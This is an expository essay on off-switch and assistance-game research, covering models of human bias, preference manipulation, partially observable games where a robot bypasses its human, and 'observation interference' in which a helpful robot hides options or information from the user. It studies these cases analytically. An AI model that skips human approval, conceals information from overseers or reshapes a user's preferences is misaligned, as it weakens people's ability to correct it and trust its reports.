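Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. In the earlier example, R was rightly 95% sure that an action was worth +10 rather than −10, and waiting for an H who errs 10% of the time lowered the expected value by 0.5 per decision. Waiting for someone who decides at random, like the toddler in the self-driving car, would lower it by 4.5, and Nayebi's R would wait for the toddler too.

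## What the models assume about people

All four Berkeley papers model the human, H, in much the same way. H is a single person whose reward parameter θ never changes. She knows θ from the start, and any mistakes she makes are random. The robots in these papers use this model to decide how much weight to give her orders, whereas Nayebi's robot waits for H whoever she is.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

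Random mistakes average out as the robot observes more of the human's choices. Milli and colleagues' convergence result relies on this, as do the learning algorithm in the cooperative game's experiment and the designer model in inverse reward design.

When a person's mistakes all go in one direction, each one can make the robot more confident in the wrong preference. Suppose the human, H, prefers tea by 2 but takes coffee every morning because the coffee machine is the first thing she sees. If the robot, R, assumes she is noisily rational with β = 1, each cup multiplies its odds in favour of coffee by about 7.4. After five cups, an R that began at even odds assigns a 99.995% probability to her preferring coffee.

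Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A robot that knows people underestimate how long their work will take can infer that she wanted to finish on time. A robot that assumes people make only random errors can't tell whether she underestimated the time, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A robot that assumes the wrong bias could do worse still. If it attributed her behaviour to a preference for short-term rewards, it might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that she could write it again.

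The off-switch game can accommodate a human with consistent biases, such as the one in Hadfield-Menell's slides who misjudges her own preferences. The robot has to know what those biases are, though, and it would have difficulty learning them.

### Why watching H is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a robot can't work out a person's preferences from her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents her preferences, plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Even if the robot knew what she would do in every situation, any reward function would be consistent with her behaviour, because some planner would turn it into that behaviour.

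Here are three explanations of an H who always takes coffee:

| What H values | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, by 2 | She picks the better option | Coffee |
| Tea, by 2 | She picks the worse option | Coffee |
| Neither | She takes coffee regardless | Coffee |

Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea 88% of the time. She could prefer coffee and usually pick the option she prefers, or prefer tea and usually pick the option she likes less. The noise in her choices doesn't help a robot tell these explanations apart, because both can account for it equally well. A robot that believes the first explanation will serve her coffee, and one that believes the second will serve her tea.

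In Armstrong and Mindermann's less contrived example, Alice holds a poker hand that only four tens would beat, and Bob is playing very confidently. She calls, so the better hand wins the money. She may have called because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he does hold them. An observer could tell which she wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she then acts sensibly.

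When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. The third kind of explanation is probably simpler than the true one, because it only has to reproduce H's behaviour. A true account also has to separate her aims from her biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true account is more complex.

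This matters for the off switch because R needs to know how often H decides correctly. Suppose R thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that H is equally likely to be someone who picks what is best for her or someone who picks what is worst. R then learns nothing from her decision. Waiting for it has an expected value of 1 and acting immediately has an expected value of 2, so R disables the switch. To avoid this, the designer has to tell R that people mostly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They hoped that a few simple ones would be enough, because people evidently make such assumptions about one another and often agree.

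*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, an idea known as resource rationality. This assumption would make it less plausible that H works out her best option and then takes the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version that explains biases by the environments in which people evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

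### Learning the biases

Shah and colleagues tested how well a robot could perform by learning from data how a person plans. They simulated 12 demonstrators in small grid worlds. One was optimal, five had a bias such as impatience or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned to imitate how each one planned. The robot then inferred the reward function and planned with it, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum reward it earned.

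| How the robot modelled the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal planner | 67.0% |
| Assumed a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. This robot inferred an almost useless reward function, even though it predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grid worlds better than the robot that started from an optimal planner (72% correct, compared with 64%).

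Learning has a drawback, because a neural network only approximates good planning. With an optimal demonstrator, a robot that used an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, against 86.9% for the one that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favorable to learning. The exact planner did better with all six noise-free demonstrators, but it earned only 8.7% with the noisy version of the optimal one. Its average over all 12 was 71.9%, well below the averages for both successful learning methods.

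These methods used 8,000 demonstrations and assumed that the demonstrator planned the same way every time, though real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Shah and colleagues recommended that, for the foreseeable future, researchers combine learning with what psychologists already know about biases.

A person's bias can even help the robot learn what she wants. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, a 2021 paper, describes a person choosing between two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the robot learns nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers, so the robot can learn her preference if it knows she is an optimist.

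### When H is still finding out

In a CIRL game, H knows her preferences, θ, from the start, but real people often have to try things to find out what they like. Chan and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which H doesn't know her preferences at first. In each round, she suggests one of several options, and R then chooses one.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) summarise the main result in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. If H is more likely to suggest the best option than any other, R can choose whichever option she has suggested most often, and the total expected loss will stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. In the standard version of the problem, where a learner has to find the best option by itself, the loss keeps growing with the number of rounds. H's suggestions are therefore very useful even though she is still learning. However, Hadfield-Menell showed in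 his thesis that R can do very badly in this kind of game if it misinterprets how she chooses them.

### Preferences that R can change

Chan and colleagues' model still assumes that H's preferences are fixed, even though she has to discover them. If R could change what she wants, her decision at the off switch would be much weaker evidence of whether R's action is good for her. Suppose R plans an action worth −10 to her, but can first persuade her to like it, which lowers her payoff by 1 and makes the action worth +10 to her. She then lets R go ahead. She has gained 9 by her new preferences but lost 11 by her old ones.

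In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, extended the MDP so that R's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world. Deciding which θ should be used to judge each of R's actions is harder than including a changing θ in the model.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100 to him. If the system adds up Bob's reward as he judges it at the time, the total reaches +100 at the third step and keeps rising. So if the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

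One remedy is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, which protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one and try to win him back if he changes his mind.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person for the worse. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him when he is miserable.

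Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences count. Each either allowed influence that people would probably object to or made the system too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the system could then only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues doubted that any rule would give a definitive answer, but they were cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another acceptably without such a rule.

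*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so R cannot assume those preferences already exist to be discovered. The paper points out that a system that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express might respect their agency or might be shaping what they want, and that we can't tell which by measuring how well it satisfies those preferences. The system that converted Bob, for example, does well on that measure even though it changed what he wanted.

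### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether R should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They use "preferentist" for the common assumptions that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, and that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. They cite the cooperative game as an example of work that represents human preferences with a reward function.

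One objection to the Berkeley models is that some options can't be ranked. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without considering them equally good. If she did consider them exactly equal, a slightly better job in one country would settle the matter, but it might not. In the models, θ gives every option a number, so one of any two options is always better unless they tie exactly. R's uncertainty about θ doesn't solve this, because R keeps looking for a ranking that H doesn't have.

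Another objection is that the usual kind of reward function scores each step separately, so it can't reward H for keeping a promise unless the description of the current state records that she made one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences come from values and reasons. A robot that knows only which of two options she chose has little basis for predicting what she would want in an unfamiliar situation.

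They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet standards that the people affected have agreed on for a good assistant. Like the robot R, it would admit that it was unsure what its user wanted. When she faced a hard choice, it would help her understand the options without trying to steer her towards one. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and it might refuse to help her harm others.

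This proposal keeps much of the Berkeley approach. The assistant would still have to learn what each user wants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work well for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also accept that uncertainty about the utility function might prevent some dangerous incentives. But they reject extending the reward function from those tasks to everything a person cares about. Their alternative is much less precise, however, and it would be hard to prove theorems about a good assistant without first specifying what a good assistant does.

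### More than one person

A single human has no reason to mislead the robot about what she wants, because the robot is trying to get it for her. That changes when the robot works for several people. Fickinger and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, studied a robot that tries to maximise the total reward of a group while each member cares only about her own.

Suppose a robot, R, serves Ann and Ben the same drink. Ann values coffee at 0.6, tea at 0.4 and water at 0, while Ben values coffee at 0, tea at 0.4 and water at 0.6. R asks them for these numbers and picks the drink with the highest total. Either person can exaggerate by reporting 1 for their favourite and 0 for the rest.

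| Ann | Ben | R serves | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Tea | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exaggerates | Honest | Coffee | 0.6 | 0 |
| Honest | Exaggerates | Water | 0 | 0.6 |
| Exaggerates | Exaggerates | Coffee or water, at random | 0.3 on average | 0.3 on average |

Each of them does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but if both exaggerate they are worse off than if both had been honest.

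A cleverer way of combining their answers won't remove the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that everyone can have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do only if the procedure lets one person decide, limits the choice to two outcomes, or picks at random between procedures of these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues applied this to robots that learn from demonstrations. In their grid world, one person did best by demonstrating honestly when her partner cared about one of the same features, but she did better with a misleading demonstration when her partner cared only about something else.

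In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly work out a misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of cheating offers little protection. They proposed having R learn from work that matters to the people doing it. If Ann had to drink whatever she chose while R was watching, a false choice would leave her with a drink she liked less. In a vote with three people and three options, a voter has a reason to consider the others' votes under one third of possible preferences. The share falls to one ninth if she also receives whatever she votes for and values that as much as the group's result.

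Fickinger and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter took less than a day to teach it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences.

The remedy may be hard to apply to a useful robot. In the grid world, the second person became honest only when she cared more than 100 times as much about her own demonstration as about what the robot did afterwards. If a robot learned for a day and then worked for years, its later work would matter far more to her than the demonstration.

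The off-switch theorem also needs a single human, H. If the robot, R, serves a group and one member, Ann, presses the switch, R learns that the action is bad for Ann, but it could still be good for the group.

### How far the first models can stretch

The Berkeley papers' assumptions about people are defensible in first models. Making the human, H, steady, well informed and alone lets researchers isolate the effect of the robot R's ignorance of θ, the human's preferences. The assumptions are also explicit, so others can drop them one at a time, as Shah, Chan, Carroll, Fickinger and their colleagues did.

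Some assumptions are easier to drop than others. If the human has biases or is still learning what she likes, the robot's inference is harder, but there is still a θ to infer. If her preferences can change, or if there are several people, the robot could know everything about everyone and still not know what to maximise. Someone has to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences count, and how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

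Dropping assumptions one at a time can also miss problems that arise from a combination. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one in an appendix. Suppose H makes mistakes, so her own choices score 8 out of a possible 10 by her own θ, and R can influence her. R could raise the score to 10 by making her choose perfectly, through manipulation or even force. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot should sometimes disobey an irrational person for her own good. A robot that best served her preferences would take control away from her, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the "darker side" of that argument. They add that their model can't yet represent her self-determination, so losing it doesn't lower the score.

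## When human and robot see different things

In the original off-switch game, H knows what the action is worth to her, and R has no relevant information that she lacks. Real assistants often have information that the user lacks, such as the details of code they have just written. Several researchers, many of them at CHAI, have since examined whether R would still wait for a rational H who lacks some of R's information.

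### Waiting for someone who knows less

In 2025, Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept R's three moves but gave each player an incomplete view of the world. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a state s from a distribution that both players know. H receives one observation and R another, with probabilities that depend on s.
2. R acts, waits for H, or switches itself off.
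3. If R waits, H lets it go ahead or switches it off.
4. Both receive u_a(s) if the action goes ahead and u_o(s) if it doesn't.

Each player's policy specifies an action for each possible observation. Garber and colleagues looked for optimal pairs of policies, those with the highest expected payoff.

In the main example, the human, H, wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot, R, writes code that suits either 1.0 or 2.0, and only R knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

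| H's version | R wrote old-style code | R wrote new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always waits, H has to decide without knowing which code she is approving. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff is 1.

The pair does better, with an expected payoff of 1.75, if R runs old-style code immediately and waits only when it has written new-style code. Although H is perfectly rational and R wants what she wants, her answer about old-style code would always be wrong. She would block it on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. R doesn't know her version, but running old-style code is worth 1 on average, while asking her is worth −0.5.

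Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it contains nothing useful that the other player doesn't already know. In their preprint, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), they prove that if R's observation is redundant, as it is in the original game, some optimal pair of policies has R always waiting. If H's observation is redundant, some optimal pair has R never waiting. They point out that the first result strengthens the 2017 one, because H only has to know whatever R knows, not everything about the action.

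### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that R may wait less often as H learns more, although these two extremes suggest that it should wait more often. In another version of the file example, H's system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and R's code is equally likely to be type A or B.

| H's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
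| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose H can see only the first digit of her version number. The best plan, worth 1, is for R to always wait and for H to approve only on 2.0. If H can see the whole number, the best plan is worth 4/3, but R waits only with type B and runs type A without asking. H can use the extra digit to block type B on version 1.0, the one disastrous combination, and approve it on 1.1. If R also asked about type A, H couldn't tell which type she was judging, and the best payoff would be 7/6.

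Taking information away from R can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues show that such cases exist but leave open whether they are common outside constructed examples.

In optimal play, better information never lowers the payoff, even when it lowers deference. This theorem needs a careful definition of "better", because mixing the players' observations can raise their payoff even though it destroys information. Suppose an action is worth 2 if two coins differ and −1 if they match. If H sees one coin and R sees the other, their best expected payoff is 0.75. If H learns only whether the coins differ and R learns nothing, their best expected payoff is 1. The theorem therefore compares cases where the noise affects each player's observation separately, apart from any randomness they share.

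Letting the players talk has similarly mixed effects. In the first file example, R can always wait if it can tell H which code it wrote, and never needs to wait if H can tell it her version. Either way they get 2, because the code runs only where it works. But when R can't describe everything it has seen, giving it slightly more possible messages may reduce deference. The preprint shows that for any number of messages, there is a game where adding one more for R makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting. Reducing the number of messages H can send may also make R wait less.

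One partial explanation is that R's waiting gives H information. In the first example, an H who knows R's policy can infer from being asked that the code is new-style. But the examples also work with an H who ignores the fact that R asked. Garber and colleagues give a more general reason. What H and R know limits the sets of situations in which they can arrange for the action to go ahead. New information makes more sets available, and the best of these may require R to wait more or less than before.

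In these games, a robot that bypasses the human is maximising her payoff, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object. Garber and colleagues reply that avoiding shutdown could still be a concern, because the payoff function may leave out some of what people want. They assume that asking the human carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round and that the human is rational.

### Why R might hide things from H

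When H ignores that R asked, giving her more information can even lower the payoff, so an R that could choose what she sees might prefer to show her less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility in CIRL games that have many steps and in which neither player necessarily sees the whole state.

They say R interferes with H's observations if it chooses one action over another that would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given her more information. One signal is more informative than another if she could produce the second by adding noise to the first, but couldn't produce the first by adding noise to the second. They avoid the word "deception" because an H who knows R's policy can still form accurate probabilities, so interference leaves her less certain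 but doesn't give her false beliefs.

If R knows nothing that H doesn't, it never needs to interfere in this way. In one example, R installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. H can then run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she wouldn't run it, so the optimal R turns logging on, even though the log may reveal a failure.

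Emmons and colleagues found three separate reasons why an R that shares H's goal might interfere.

H asks R for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Only R knows which versions are compatible with H's other software. If R can't send her a message, its best policy is to leave the incompatible versions off the list, so that whichever one she picks will work.

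This seems to contradict the rule that information never hurts a rational decision-maker, because deleting entries from a list, viewed as a single action, removes information. But if H knows that R deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn something from the shortened list that she couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair in which R's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. If R could tell H what it knew, it wouldn't have to delete anything, although they note that messages take time to read and H may misunderstand them.

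The human, H, is choosing between two computers on a cluster, both built for ordinary processors. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips and only a little about the brand of processor. The robot, R, will later have to choose a machine for her. To learn whether she prefers graphics machines, R can make one of the two look like a graphics machine and see which she picks.

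H could avoid this by using her choice between two similar machines as a code for her wider preferences, but a real person would pick the one she liked better. The incentive disappears if she can tell R her preferences directly. This case is harder to defend than the shortened list, because R interferes even when its policy is judged as a whole, and H is choosing between machines that R has misdescribed.

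If the human, H, sometimes makes mistakes, she can do better with less information from the robot, R. Suppose H is choosing between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. R can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. A noisily rational H with β = 1 gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

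The manual and the summary lead to different results because of how a noisily rational H makes mistakes. With the manual, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time when she can see that only 1 is at stake. With the summary, she thinks 4 is at stake on average, so she errs less than 2% of the time. Emmons and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but its length plays no part in this calculation. The case for hiding the manual therefore depends on whether this model of human error is accurate.

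They also simulated a shop with five products. Each product has two quality scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. H sees the first score of every product, while R sees the second score of some of them. R can hide products from H, who then chooses from the rest by their first scores, without considering why any are missing. For any fixed number of hidden products, R does best by hiding those with the lowest second scores, counting any score it can't see as 0.5.

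When R can see two of the scores and H chooses almost at random, R does best to hide four products, which in effect makes the choice for her. This raises the expected value from 1 to about 1.21, even though R knows less about the products than she does. If H never makes mistakes, hiding nothing is worth about 1.33, so hiding four products would do harm. At intermediate levels of rationality, R has to balance what it can convey by hiding a product against what H would lose. If R has no private information, every hidden product lowers the payoff. The more R can see, the more it gains by hiding products.

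Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is inherently bad. This makes oversight harder, because a user who discovers that her assistant has hidden something can't infer from that alone that it has different goals. They suggest that designers could make interference visible and let users override it.

### When R doesn't value learning

In these games R still maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly, as Good's theorem requires. If either condition fails, an agent may not value learning, which is Neth's first reason why it might not defer.

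The premise that Rob maximises expected utility matters because a more cautious Rob may prefer not to hear Alice's opinion. Suppose a hotel is worth 10 to Alice with probability 90% and −5 otherwise, and that her answer is wrong 10% of the time. After a refusal, the chance that the hotel suits her falls to 50%. A Rob who maximises expected utility would still book it, so listening to her does him no harm. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent can give extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, Rob might start from the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. This Rob wouldn't book after a refusal. Before asking, he values booking immediately at 7.15 and listening first at 6.46, because a mistaken refusal would make him give up a good booking.

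The other premise is that Rob is certain to update by Bayes' rule. In the hotel example, booking outright is worth 40 to Rob, and asking an Alice who is never wrong is worth 40.5. If Rob has a probability δ of drawing the opposite conclusion from her answer and acting on it, listening is worth 40.5 − 41δ, so he does better not to listen once δ exceeds about 1.2%. Neth adds that exact updating with continuous quantities is not computable in general.

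Both examples require Rob to hear Alice's answer and then decide for himself. If Alice is never wrong and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off in every case, so even a very cautious Rob, or one who can't update properly, has no reason to avoid it. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that his two reasons apply to different readings of the game. An agent may not want to listen if it decides afterwards, or may worry that the answer is wrong if its switch works automatically.

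### When H's answer may mislead

That worry is Neth's second reason. R may not be certain to learn H's actual preferences, because it could mishear her, or she could be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. This is consistent with all the premises of Good's theorem, but it conflicts with a further assumption of the off-switch theorem, that H's decision shows whether the action is good for her. The 1.2% threshold is specific to the hotel example. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case where Rob is confident enough in the booking that he doesn't defer.

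A designer could try to stop this by building an R that never considers that an answer might be misleading. Neth doubts this would be practical. An agent with such a poor model of people would do badly at tasks like the negotiation game Diplomacy, so people would be unlikely to use it for important work.

Neth considers the objection that refusals might be very rare. He replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading answers are common enough to make a substantial number of refusals likely. The second reply is weaker because the threshold depends on the stakes and on R's confidence, as the hotel example shows, and Neth estimates neither for real systems. He concludes more broadly that anyone who wants to prove a machine beneficial must choose between strong assumptions, which yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real machines,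 and weak assumptions, which apply more widely but prove little.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) raises a similar problem from the human's side. Under standard conditions, adopting an expert's beliefs goes together with being willing to let the expert decide. But if the expert is an AI system that may have different values, a person could reasonably trust its forecasts and still refuse to let it act on them.

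### What is left of the 2017 result

These results are all consistent with Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper. The theorem assumes an H who lets R go ahead exactly when the action is good for her, so "rational" covers both choosing sensibly and knowing what the action is worth. In the file example, H chooses sensibly but doesn't know enough. The theorem also doesn't cover an Alice who gives wrong answers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a separate result for an H who makes mistakes. It doesn't cover Neth's cautious agents either, because the paper assumes an R that maximises expected utility.

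Two of the paper's more general claims need correcting. The "exactly analogous" comparison with the value-of-information theorem fails when answers can mislead. The expectation that the paper's central lesson about uncertainty would carry over to richer settings fails in the file example, where R bypasses H even though R is uncertain, H is rational and they share a reward. Uncertainty gives R a reason to want H's information, but R will leave the decision to her only if she can use that information well without knowing what R knows.

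*The Veto Variable*, a paper from September 2026, treats the result as conditional in much the same way. In its account, R's uncertainty has to be well calibrated, and H's interventions have to be sufficiently rational signals of what she wants. It also repeats the 2017 paper's warning about an R that can get the same information elsewhere.

### Asking as a warning

If H knows less than R, it matters whether she understands why R is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines a warehouse robot that is about to make a fast grasp from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is failing, but the operator can't see this. The grasp is worth −840 to her if the bracket is failing and 430 if it is sound. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is failing, so she expects the grasp to be worth 49.

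Asking reduces the payoff by 100. If the operator doesn't treat the request as evidence, she will let the robot proceed. The robot foresees this, so it doesn't ask, and it topples the stack. If both understand that it asks only when it has seen a danger, she stops it. The robot thinks it 50% likely that she wouldn't object to the grasp even with a failing bracket. Asking is still worthwhile, and the shared understanding raises the average payoff by 96. Tong calls the set of cases where this understanding would prevent such accidents a "slab" of avoidable harm. With these payoffs, the slab covers every case where the operator puts the chance of danger below about 34% and the robot thinks it at least 12% likely that she would object.

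Repetition can solve the problem in two ways. The operator may see enough accidents to become suspicious. With a failing bracket, 90% of grasps drop something, which never happens with a sound one. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore the request this time, so that she knows about the danger in the next round. If the robot gives enough weight to later rounds, this is better than never asking, but it doesn't prevent the first accident. Tong leaves open how best to combine the two methods.

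Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. This choice is taken from *The Oversight Game* (2025), where R's willingness to ask comes from learned rewards, not from uncertainty about H's preferences. In the original off-switch game, R could also switch itself off. With that option, a robot that saw the failing bracket could decline to make the grasp. In the warehouse example, declining would be better than asking, even if the operator understood the request, unless the other kind of operator valued the dangerous grasp at more than 200.

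## From grid worlds to trained assistants

Reviewers had asked the Berkeley group for evidence beyond toy problems, but for years researchers solved only very small assistance games. A robot that plays such a game optimally has to plan around everything it might later learn about the human. It is much easier to build a robot that first learns a reward function and then optimises it, so the first question is what researchers would give up by choosing that simpler design.

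### Learning first, or acting while unsure

Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues answered it in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained their argument with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and the robot can't reach her, so it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants, and finishes the pie.

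A reward-learning robot can't plan to ask Alice a question later, because it has two separate modules. The first estimates what Alice wants and passes that estimate, which may be a probability distribution, to the second. The second maximises expected reward under the estimate, and its available actions don't include asking her anything.

Suppose the right pie is worth 9 to Alice and a wrong one is worth 0. The crust and the filling take an hour each, and every hour she waits subtracts 1 from that value. An R that guesses earns 3 on average. An R that finishes learning before it starts to cook earns 7, because she waits two hours. If R has the crust ready when she gets home, it earns 8.

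Shah described two further benefits. An assistive R can limit its questions to those that affect its plans. A household robot designed only to learn θ might ask what colour Alice would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed. Her answers would reveal something about θ but would probably never change what R does. R can also learn and help during the same task. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

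These advantages disappear if all the communication happens before R acts, as in the apprenticeship version of the CIRL game. Alternating between the two modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't restore the advantages, because the planning module still doesn't factor in what R will learn next.

The argument is about optimal robots, and Shah acknowledged that computing what an optimal robot would do is intractable in general. He still agreed with the paper's main point but had no plans for further technical work on it, and he thought developing algorithms for it was a less valuable use of his time.

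### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell and Dragan, developed such an algorithm in *AssistanceZero*. They tested it in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. H and R work on a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. They can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, though few are valid at any moment.

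Here θ is the finished house. Only H can see it, as a transparent blueprint. Both players earn 1 for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The houses came from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers held some out for testing. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games.

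Because R can't store a probability for every possible house, a neural network estimates how likely each block type is at each position, which takes about 11,000 numbers. These are enough to calculate the average value of a single action. If the network estimates a 0.7 probability that an empty position should contain stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the probability is 0.4, placing stone is worth −0.2, and R does better to work elsewhere or watch H.

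Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely after they turn out well. The resulting assistant built almost nothing. Early in training, most blocks R placed were wrong, and the reward was noisy because it also depended on H's actions, so R learned mainly that building loses points.

Rewarding R only for the blocks it placed itself, with a bonus for correct placement, helped slightly. But an R with that reward is no longer playing an assistance game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that it could be dangerous. R might gain by keeping H from placing blocks so that it could place them itself, whereas with a shared reward it gets the same reward whichever of them places the blocks.

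### Planning with a guessed goal

AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what H does and the reward depends on θ, so the network has to predict both. It has four outputs:

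- how promising each of R's actions looks
- the total reward to expect from here on
- a probability distribution over θ
- a probability distribution over H's next action

To choose an action, R repeats the following simulation many times:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that the network recommends, that did well in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for H from the network's predictions.
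3. It works out the resulting state, updates its prediction of θ to reflect what H did in the simulation, and averages the reward over the possible goals.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. The network estimates the reward still to come, and R uses the total to revise its estimates for the actions that led there.

R then favours the action it tried most often. Because the third step updates the prediction of θ, R can take into account what it expects to learn from H when it plans, as the pie-baking robot does.

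R trains by playing many games with a simulated human. The network learns to imitate the choices the search arrives at, and to predict the reward, the house and H's actions, for which the simulation supplies the correct answers. A version of the network without memory contributed nothing useful to the house, presumably because R has to combine clues from many of H's earlier actions.

The table shows the results on houses that R had not seen in training, with a simulated H.

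| Assistant | House completed | Blocks H placed or broke | Share of the house R built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### How people build

An assistant that works well with a simulated human may fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recorded five people building a total of 18 houses, half of them with help from an experienced player, and compared eight models of H with what these people did.

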